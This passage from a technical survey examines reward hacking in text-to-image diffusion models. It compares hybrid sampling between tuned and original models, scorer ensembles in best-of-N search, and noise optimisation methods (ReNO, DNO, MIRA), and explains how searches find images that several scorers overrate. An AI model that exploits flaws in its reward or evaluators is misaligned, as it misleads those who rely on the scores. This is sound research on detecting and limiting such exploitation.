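| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 1.6 | 0.2 | 8 |

At t = 0.9, the clusters overlap almost completely, and a sample can still end up in either one. At t = 0.2, they are eight standard deviations apart, so the remaining steps only refine the sample's position within its cluster.

For pictures, the two clusters might be images with a dog on the left and images with a dog on the right. The dog's position affects thousands of pixels together, so the network can recognise it through a lot of noise. A hair or a skin pore affects only a few pixels and stays hidden until late in generation. The original model can therefore still decide what the fur looks like, but moving the dog would contradict strong evidence in the image it receives.

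Colour probably falls between the two. The original model can avoid the harsh highlights and extra saturation that the tuned model would have added in the last steps. But it is less likely to remove a strong tint already covering the whole picture, because it can treat the tint as part of the scene's lighting.

The last five steps may cover more than a fifth of the denoising process. With evenly spaced steps, 20% noise remains after 20 of 25 steps. But MixGRPO shifts its sampling towards the noisy end during training, with a shift value of 3. The usual formula for this shift, 3t/(1 + 2t), raises a noise level of t = 0.2 to 0.43. If sampling after training uses the same shift, the original model takes over when the image is still about 43% noise, and so has more room to change its colour and medium-sized details.

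Exploits that affect the composition should remain after the handover. One example is the bare scenes that Liang and colleagues found after GenEval training, where the background is already missing when the original model takes over. A person with a bear's head, one of the faults that Hong and colleagues found, would be equally hard to undo if it formed in the early steps. The original model may make such mistakes too. Hybrid inference is also unlikely to restore variety if the tuned model has already given every picture a similar layout.

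### The reverse order: annealed importance guidance

Jena and colleagues wanted to restore that variety, so they gave the early steps to the original model instead. Their method, annealed importance guidance (AIG), gradually blends the predictions of the two models:

prediction = γ(t) · original model + (1 − γ(t)) · tuned model

As t decreases from T to 0, γ falls from 1 to 0 according to γ(t) = 1 − ((T − t)/T)^p. With a larger p, the original model dominates for longer. The next table compares AIG at p = 2, the setting used for the sample images, with MixGRPO's handover at 80%.

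| Sampling completed | Tuned model's weight in AIG | Tuned model's weight in MixGRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1 |
| 20% | 0.04 | 1 |
| 40% | 0.16 | 1 |
| 60% | 0.36 | 1 |
| 80% | 0.64 | 0 from here on |

AIG needs predictions from both models at almost every step, so it takes roughly twice as much computation as MixGRPO's handover.

Jena and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 and Stable Diffusion XL on PickScore and HPSv2 separately, with a gradient-based method called DRaFT. They compared AIG with two other ways of keeping a model close to the original, a KL penalty during training and LoRA scaling, which multiplies the change in the model's weights by a number between 0 and 1 after training. To measure diversity, they generated 50 images for each of 40 prompts and compared their spread with that of the original model's images.

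AIG gave the best combinations of reward and diversity for both generators when they were tuned on PickScore. Its advantage was smaller when they were tuned on HPSv2. The KL penalty was hard to set. A strength of 10 gave good images with Stable Diffusion XL, but Stable Diffusion 1.4 broke down at that strength and worked best at 0.1. Each value took 32 GPU-hours to test, while AIG's schedule can be changed after training.

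The human evidence for AIG is stronger than that for MixGRPO's handover. In a study, 36 participants cast more than 1,500 votes comparing sets of nine images from AIG with sets from the ordinary tuned model. They favoured AIG for diversity and quality, with no loss of prompt match, and this held across both generators and both scorers. They did not compare AIG with the KL penalty or LoRA scaling, so the study doesn't show that people would prefer it to either.

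Jena and colleagues use "reward hacking" mainly to mean a loss of diversity, and they prove that it is inevitable if training maximises the average reward without any restraint. Suppose a generator can make three images, scoring 0.30, 0.31 and 0.32. Making them equally often gives an average of 0.31, but making only the third gives 0.32, so unrestrained training ends with a single image. This would happen even with a perfect scorer, so the proof concerns a different problem from the exploitation of a scorer's errors.

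Mixing reward models has a limit, because a weighted sum of scorers is still a single reward with a highest-scoring image. Jena and colleagues make a similar argument about randomly switching off parts of a scorer during training. The average over all the random choices is itself a scorer, which would explain why earlier experiments lost diversity even with more than 95% of the scorer switched off.

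AIG has the opposite weakness to MixGRPO's handover, because it depends on the original model's early layout having a high-scoring version nearby. This usually holds for style but may not for the number or position of objects, and Jena and colleagues found little improvement in prompt match. AIG also keeps more of the style learned in tuning. On prompts for photographs, the tuned models' images looked like cartoons, and AIG had a slightly lower CLIP score than LoRA scaling.

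AIG and MixGRPO's handover may both work partly because they use the tuned model at the sampling steps that training directly affected. Jena and colleagues sent gradients only through the last step, and AIG gives the tuned model the most influence near the end. MixGRPO updated early and middle steps, and it hands the last ones back to the original model. Neither paper tests the other's order on its own models. Such a test would show how much the better order depends on the training and how much on the exploit.

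## Several scorers at test time with an unchanged generator

Unlike hybrid inference, which starts each image with a tuned model, test-time search leaves the generator's weights unchanged. It uses extra computation on each prompt to find noise that leads to a high-scoring image. Because the search optimizes a score, it can still find images that the scorer overrates, so developers again combine scorers to make this less likely.

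### Selecting images and optimising noise

The simplest form of selection is best-of-N, which generates N images from different starting noises, scores them all and keeps the highest-scoring one. It works with any scorer, and the compute required grows in proportion to N.

Optimisation starts from one noise sample and repeatedly changes it to raise the score. Most methods compute the gradient of the score with respect to the noise, which requires a differentiable scorer and backpropagation through the generator. Some methods change only the starting noise, and others also change the noise that the sampler adds at later steps.

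Keeping the generator's weights fixed limits how far a test-time search can go. Training can make a rare kind of image the usual result for every prompt, while best-of-N can make it at most N times as common. If that kind of image makes up a share p of the generator's output for a prompt, the chance that N samples include at least one is at most N · p. With N = 100, a kind of image that appears once in a million samples would turn up in at most one in 10,000 searches.

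Optimisation has no such limit, because it can move towards noise that random sampling would almost never produce. Even with the generator's weights fixed, either method can still choose bad images that the generator already makes and the scorers overrate.

### A rare image that fools both scorers

Suppose scorers A and B both give a good image a 7. For one prompt, 5% of the generator's images get an undeserved 10 from A. Most of these get only a 3 from B, but a tenth of them, or 0.5% of all images, get an undeserved 10 from B as well.

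With A alone, any image that fools A wins. With the two scores added together, an image that fools only A gets 13 and loses to a sound image with 14, but an image that fools both gets 20 and always wins. The chance that N images include at least one from a group with share p is 1 − (1 − p)^N, which gives:

| N | A alone selects an image that fools A | A and B select an image that fools both |
|---|---|---|
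| 1 | 5% | 0.5% |
| 4 | 19% | 2% |
| 16 | 56% | 8% |
| 64 | 96% | 27% |
| 256 | almost 100% | 72% |

The second scorer makes the winning exploit ten times rarer, so the search must be about ten times larger to find it equally often. This protection is useful at N = 16 but much less so at N = 256. If B also wrongly scored 5% of images highly and its errors were independent of A's, only 0.25% of images would exploit both scorers, and the chance of finding at least one at N = 256 would be 47%. Correlated errors, which also limit a mixture of reward models in training, reduce the protection.

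The example leaves out the benefit of searching. In practice, images vary in quality, so a larger N also provides better sound images to choose from. Whether more search helps depends on how often the best sound image still outscores the exploits.

### Averaging ranks across scorers

*Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps* (Ma, Tong and colleagues, 2025; not the HPSv3 team) measured both effects. It calls the scorers verifiers and uses "verifier hacking" to mean a search that overfits to a verifier's bias. The main generator was FLUX.1-dev, and the scorers were the aesthetic predictor, the CLIP score and ImageReward.

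They also combined the three scorers into an ensemble. Each scorer ranks the candidates, and the program keeps the image with the best average rank, much as the inpainting ensemble did when it labelled training pairs. If all three scorers rank a flawed image first, the program still keeps it.

The next table shows best-of-N results on DrawBench, a set of 200 varied prompts. Each search ran the generator's network 2,880 times per prompt, enough for 96 images at 30 steps each. The last column shows image ratings out of 100 from Gemini 1.5 Flash, a multimodal language model.

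| Scorer used in the search | Aesthetic | CLIP | ImageReward | Gemini rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 5.79 | 0.71 | 0.97 | 84.29 |
| Aesthetic | 6.38 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 86.04 |
| CLIP | 5.68 | 0.82 | 1.22 | 86.15 |
| ImageReward | 5.81 | 0.74 | 1.58 | 87.09 |
| Ensemble | 6.06 | 0.77 | 1.41 | 88.18 |

Searching on either the aesthetic score or the CLIP score lowered the other by only about 2%, and Gemini's rating still rose. Ma and colleagues explain that the selected images still come from what the generator learned, so search favours images that one scorer rates highly without causing the collapse that training can cause.

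The ensemble raised all three scores, though each rose less than when the search used that scorer alone. Its Gemini rating, the only held-out measure for the ensemble, was the highest in the table.

ImageReward alone beat the ensemble in all six categories of T2I-CompBench, which doesn't measure general appeal. For shapes, the scores were 0.627 with ImageReward, 0.596 with the ensemble and 0.519 without search. Ma and colleagues attribute the difference to the aesthetic predictor, which lowered most of the T2I-CompBench scores when used alone. Including a scorer that is irrelevant to the task reduces the influence of the useful ones.

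### What happens as the search grows

Ma and colleagues also report how Gemini's ratings changed as the ensemble search on FLUX.1-dev became longer:

| Search iterations | Overall | Prompt accuracy | Originality | Visual quality | Consistency | Emotional resonance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.29 | 89.35 | 67.58 | 93.00 | 97.04 | 73.99 |
| 4 | 85.17 | 91.33 | 68.49 | 93.42 | 96.99 | 75.31 |
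| 16 | 86.42 | 91.95 | 71.52 | 93.76 | 97.24 | 76.30 |
| 64 | 88.08 | 93.83 | 75.38 | 93.57 | 97.04 | 79.34 |

The overall rating kept rising up to 64 iterations, so there is no sign of harmful over-search in that range. But almost all the gain came from originality, emotional resonance and prompt accuracy. Visual quality rose by about half a point, and consistency, or how well the parts of the picture fit together, ended where it began. PixArt-Σ, a smaller generator, showed a similar pattern.

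Consistency started at 97 out of 100, so it had little room to improve. Gemini may also have missed faults, as the automated scorers did in the Janus-Pro experiments. Ma and colleagues report no human ratings that could settle this.

They also tested two kinds of search that stay closer to their starting point than best-of-N does, which should make them slower to find a scorer's errors. Zero-order search starts from one noise, tries small changes to it, moves to the best of them and repeats. Search over paths adds noise back to partly denoised images, continues from several versions and keeps the best. With the ensemble, Gemini rated the results 87.25 for zero-order search and 86.84 for search over paths, against 88.18 for best-of-N. Best-of-N also had the highest rating with each of the three single scorers, so at this budget the harm from staying close to the starting point outweighed the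 benefit.

Harm did appear in a simpler task, where the generator SiT-XL drew pictures of a given class, such as "volcano". The team selected images by how confidently a classifier recognised the class. As the search grew, the Inception Score, which is higher for recognisable images, kept improving, but beyond a certain point the FID got worse. FID compares the whole set of generated images with real photographs, so it also reflects variety. Other measures confirmed that individual images were getting better while the set became less varied.

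This is closer to the loss of diversity that Jena and colleagues studied than to exploiting a scorer's mistakes. Scorers that rate one image at a time can't correct it, even in an ensemble. Ma and colleagues suggest using scorers that rate a whole set of images.

### ReNO: optimising the noise with four scorers

Optimising noise is slow when the generator needs many denoising steps. DOODL, an earlier method, took about 20 minutes per image on a 50-step model, and a gradient that passes through that many steps can also vanish or grow out of control. For ReNO, Eyring and colleagues used one-step generators such as SD-Turbo, which cut the time to 20–50 seconds per image on an A100 data-centre GPU.

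ReNO maximises

λ_1 · R_1(G(ε, p), p) + … + λ_4 · R_4(G(ε, p), p) + 0.01 · K(ε)

where ε is the starting noise, p is the prompt, G(ε, p) is the resulting image, R_1 to R_4 are the four scorers and λ_1 to λ_4 are their weights. The program generates an image, scores it, and moves the noise in the direction that raises the total, with a cap on the size of the gradient. It does this 50 times and returns the highest-scoring image it produced along the way.

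The last term keeps the noise plausible:

K(ε) = (d − 1) · log‖ε‖ − ‖ε‖²/2

Here d is the number of values in the noise and ‖ε‖ is its length, the square root of the sum of its squared values. Random noise with many values nearly always has a length close to √d. K is highest at a length of √(d − 1), which is about 128 for 16,384 values. A length of 138 would reduce the total by about 1, as much as losing one point of ImageReward.

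But K depends only on the length of the noise vector. Noise with one value of 128 and zeros everywhere else gets the same K as ordinary noise, although random sampling would never produce it. The term therefore rules out noise that is too strong or too weak, but not noise with an unusual pattern. The short run and the capped gradient have to protect against unusual patterns.

Eyring and colleagues chose the weights to suit the scorers' scales, with extra emphasis on ImageReward:

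| Scorer | Typical range | Weight | Width of range × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | −2 to 2 | 1 | 4 |
| HPSv2.1 | 0.2 to 0.4 | 5 | 1 |
| CLIP | 0 to 1 | 1 | 1 |
| PickScore | 20 to 30 | 0.05 | 0.5 |

In practice, ImageReward probably has even more influence. When the team left out each scorer in turn and optimised SD-Turbo's noise on the other three, the omitted score still rose. Multiplied by the usual weights, the increases were 0.69 for ImageReward, 0.22 for HPSv2.1, 0.06 for PickScore and 0.03 for CLIP.

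### Whether four scorers beat one

The team tested every combination of the four scorers on SD-Turbo. The first three columns show T2I-CompBench scores for giving objects the right attributes, and the last shows the aesthetic predictor's score, which none of the runs optimised.

| Scorers optimised | Colour | Shape | Texture | Aesthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.551 | 0.445 | 0.569 | 5.647 |
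| CLIP | 0.663 | 0.550 | 0.662 | 5.475 |
| PickScore | 0.634 | 0.507 | 0.624 | 5.711 |
| HPSv2.1 | 0.644 | 0.545 | 0.686 | 5.752 |
| ImageReward | 0.772 | 0.610 | 0.733 | 5.611 |
| HPSv2.1 and ImageReward | 0.771 | 0.623 | 0.752 | 5.692 |
| All four | 0.783 | 0.624 | 0.747 | 5.704 |

CLIP and ImageReward improved content but lowered the aesthetic score, while the other two scorers raised both by smaller amounts. Using all four together gave large content gains and a better aesthetic score than the original. Using only HPSv2.1 and ImageReward gave nearly the same result.

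ImageReward's lead in content may be partly an artefact, because T2I-CompBench checks attributes with a question-answering model from the BLIP family and ImageReward is also built on BLIP. Noise that exploits a weakness in BLIP could raise both scores. The same caveat applies to ImageReward's win over Ma and colleagues' ensemble on this benchmark. GenEval is a more independent check because it uses an object detector. The full mixture raised SD-Turbo's GenEval score from 0.49 to 0.62. Counting improved from 0.38 to 0.60, but position only from 0.07 to 0.12.

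The mixture also has limited variety because ReNO's version of the CLIP score uses the same ViT-H/14 backbone as HPSv2.1 and PickScore. These three scorers may therefore make related errors, and only ImageReward has a different design. When the team left PickScore out of the search, its score improved on 91% of SD-Turbo's images, but two of the three remaining scorers shared its backbone. The result for ImageReward is more convincing because its score improved on 90% of images even though all three scorers in the search had a different backbone.

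High scores didn't always go with accurate content. In those tests, PixArt-α DMD, another one-step generator, scored highest on HPSv2.1, PickScore and ImageReward and tied with SD-Turbo for the highest CLIP score. Yet with all four scorers in use, it had the lowest GenEval result of the five generators, at 0.59. This doesn't prove hacking, because it had also started lowest, at 0.45. But a developer who compared generators by their scores would have picked the least accurate one. Eyring and colleagues also briefly tried the aesthetic predictor as an objective, and its score rose, but the images didn't always look better.

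In the human study, paid online participants compared pairs of images for about 1,000 prompts from Parti-Prompts. SD-Turbo with ReNO won 77% of comparisons with plain SD-Turbo and more than 60% with each of the other models, including the 50-step Stable Diffusion XL. HyperSDXL, a stronger one-step generator, won more than 60% of comparisons with its own unoptimised images when it used ReNO, and 54% with the 8-billion-parameter Stable Diffusion 3. Participants favoured ReNO more strongly for how the images looked than for how well they matched the prompt. They did not compare images made using the four-scorer mixture with images made using a single scorer, so the study shows that the whole method improves images but not that mixing scorers prevented hacking.

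ReNO didn't reduce variety either. Eyring and colleagues generated images from 50 seeds for each of 110 prompts and used DINO, a vision model, to measure how similar they were. ReNO lowered the similarity of SD-Turbo's images from 0.770 to 0.712. Each search starts from its own noise and moves only a short distance from it, so different seeds don't have to converge on one favoured image as they can after training.

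ReNO also raised the colour score on T2I-CompBench more than tuning did. DPO on more than 800,000 preferences raised Stable Diffusion XL's score from 0.637 to 0.679, while ReNO raised SDXL-Turbo's from 0.615 to 0.780. The BLIP connection may inflate ReNO's figure. Tuning is also done only once, whereas ReNO repeats its search for every image, which takes 50 seconds and 39 GB of graphics memory with HyperSDXL.

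### When noise optimisation goes further: MIRA

ReNO adjusts one set of noise values for a one-step generator. Direct Noise Optimisation (DNO), also from 2024, adjusts the noise at every step of an ordinary diffusion model. With 100 steps, it can change about a hundred times as many values as with one step, which gives it far more ways to raise the score.

In *MIRA*, Zhai, Singh and colleagues (2025) show how severe reward hacking can be with a single scorer. They ran DNO on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with the prompt "generate an image of a fly" and the aesthetic score as the reward. The score rose sharply, but the final image contained no fly. When they rewarded darkness, DNO produced almost black pictures that left out the white cat requested in the prompt. These failures occurred even though the version they tested had a term to keep the noise plausible.

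They argue that such terms can't prevent hacking, because a tiny change in the noise can produce a very different image. Their proof uses a one-dimensional generator that multiplies its input by θ at each step and adds fresh noise with variance σ². After many steps, two starting points a distance Δ apart produce outputs that differ, in KL divergence, by about

(θ² − 1) · Δ² / (2σ²)

With Δ = 0.1 and σ = 1, this is 0.015 if θ = 2 but about 50 if θ = 100. So no limit on the noise is safe for every possible generator. But a trained generator has a fixed sensitivity, so a tight enough limit could still work for it.

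MIRA limits the change in the images instead. Its loss is

−reward + β · KL(images from the optimised noise ‖ images from the original noise)

Nobody can compute this divergence for a real image generator, so Zhai and colleagues replace it with

the sum over steps of σ_t² · (‖s(x_t | z_0)‖² − ‖s(x_t | z)‖²)

where z_0 is the original noise, z is the optimised noise, σ_t sets the weight of each step, and s is the direction in which the model would change the noisy image x_t to make it more probable. The substitute is only a rough measure of distance. It compares two totals, so two very different images with equal totals count as identical, and it can be negative, which a real KL divergence can't.

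CMMD, a separate measure that is lower when two sets of images are more similar, supports the claim that MIRA stays closer to the original model. The CMMD relative to ordinary Stable Diffusion 1.5 images was 0.281 for DNO and 0.063 for MIRA.

The next table gives results for 45 prompts that each name an animal, with the aesthetic score as the only reward. GPT-4o made the comparisons in the last column.

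| Method | Aesthetic | CLIP | Preferred to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 5.37 | – | – |
| Best of 50 | 6.11 | 24.1 | 55.6% |
| DNO | 9.04 | 23.0 | 42.2% |
| MIRA | 5.65 | 26.0 | 60.0% |

DNO's score of 9.04 is far higher than any score reached by selection, yet GPT-4o preferred the original images to DNO's. This is the clearest example here of optimisation pushing a score beyond the range where it is informative. Best-of-50 raised the score much less and did not visibly harm the images.

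MIRA raised the aesthetic score by only 0.28, less than half the gain from best-of-50, so its images may look better than DNO's mainly because it optimised less. A fair test would stop DNO at a score of 5.65 and then compare the images. Zhai and colleagues don't report such a test, though they acknowledge that stopping early would give higher CLIP scores and lower rewards. MIRA also takes about five minutes per image, compared with 1.6 minutes for best-of-50. When the team gave both methods the same time, GPT-4o preferred MIRA for 24 of 45 prompts (53%), which is not a clear difference.

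GPT-4o was instructed to avoid overly vibrant colours and unnatural lighting, so its verdicts would count against DNO's typical faults. But in a study with 100 volunteers, people also preferred MIRA. It won 80% of comparisons with DNO on Stable Diffusion 1.5, and only 56% on the newer Stable Diffusion XL with HPSv2 as the reward.

Zhai and colleagues optimised one reward at a time, so their results can't show whether a mixture would have prevented reward hacking in DNO. Their most relevant test compared MIRA with ReNO on SDXL-Turbo, and people preferred MIRA 63% of the time. They describe this test as optimising HPSv2 but also say that they ran most baselines with default settings, which for ReNO would mean all four scorers, so the result is hard to interpret as evidence for or against mixing.

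### How much search is too much

Zhai and colleagues' best-of-N runs show what happened to GPT-4o's preferences as N grew from 30 to 50, again with one reward at a time:

| N | Preferred to original, aesthetic reward | Brightness reward | Darkness reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 51.1% | 80.1% | 62.2% |
| 40 | 55.6% | 77.8% | 63.3% |
| 50 | 55.6% | 75.6% | 61.1% |

The brightness column falls steadily, which is consistent with longer searches finding images that were bright and little else, but the total fall is only about two prompts, at 2.2 points each. The range of N is also too narrow to show much, because the limit on how much selection can amplify a rare exploit rises by only two thirds between 30 and 50.

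The kind of search mattered more than its length in these experiments, but gradients weren't always more effective. With HPSv2 as the reward, best-of-50 raised the score from 0.278 to 0.321, while DNO reached only 0.287. Ma and colleagues also found no large advantage for gradients over zero-order search in their class-based task. How far a method can exploit a scorer evidently depends on both the scorer and the search.

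DNO's aesthetic score also rose steadily as the sampler used more denoising steps, which gave DNO more noise to adjust. MIRA's score stayed almost flat. Developers normally add steps to improve image quality, but here the extra steps also made the scorer easier to exploit.

*Inference-time Scaling of Diffusion Models through Classical Search* (2025) warns that people could use images found through search to attack scorers, and suggests using the same images to train more robust ones. Best-of-N is well suited to finding such images, because those that every scorer in a mixture prefers but human raters do not reveal errors that the scorers share.
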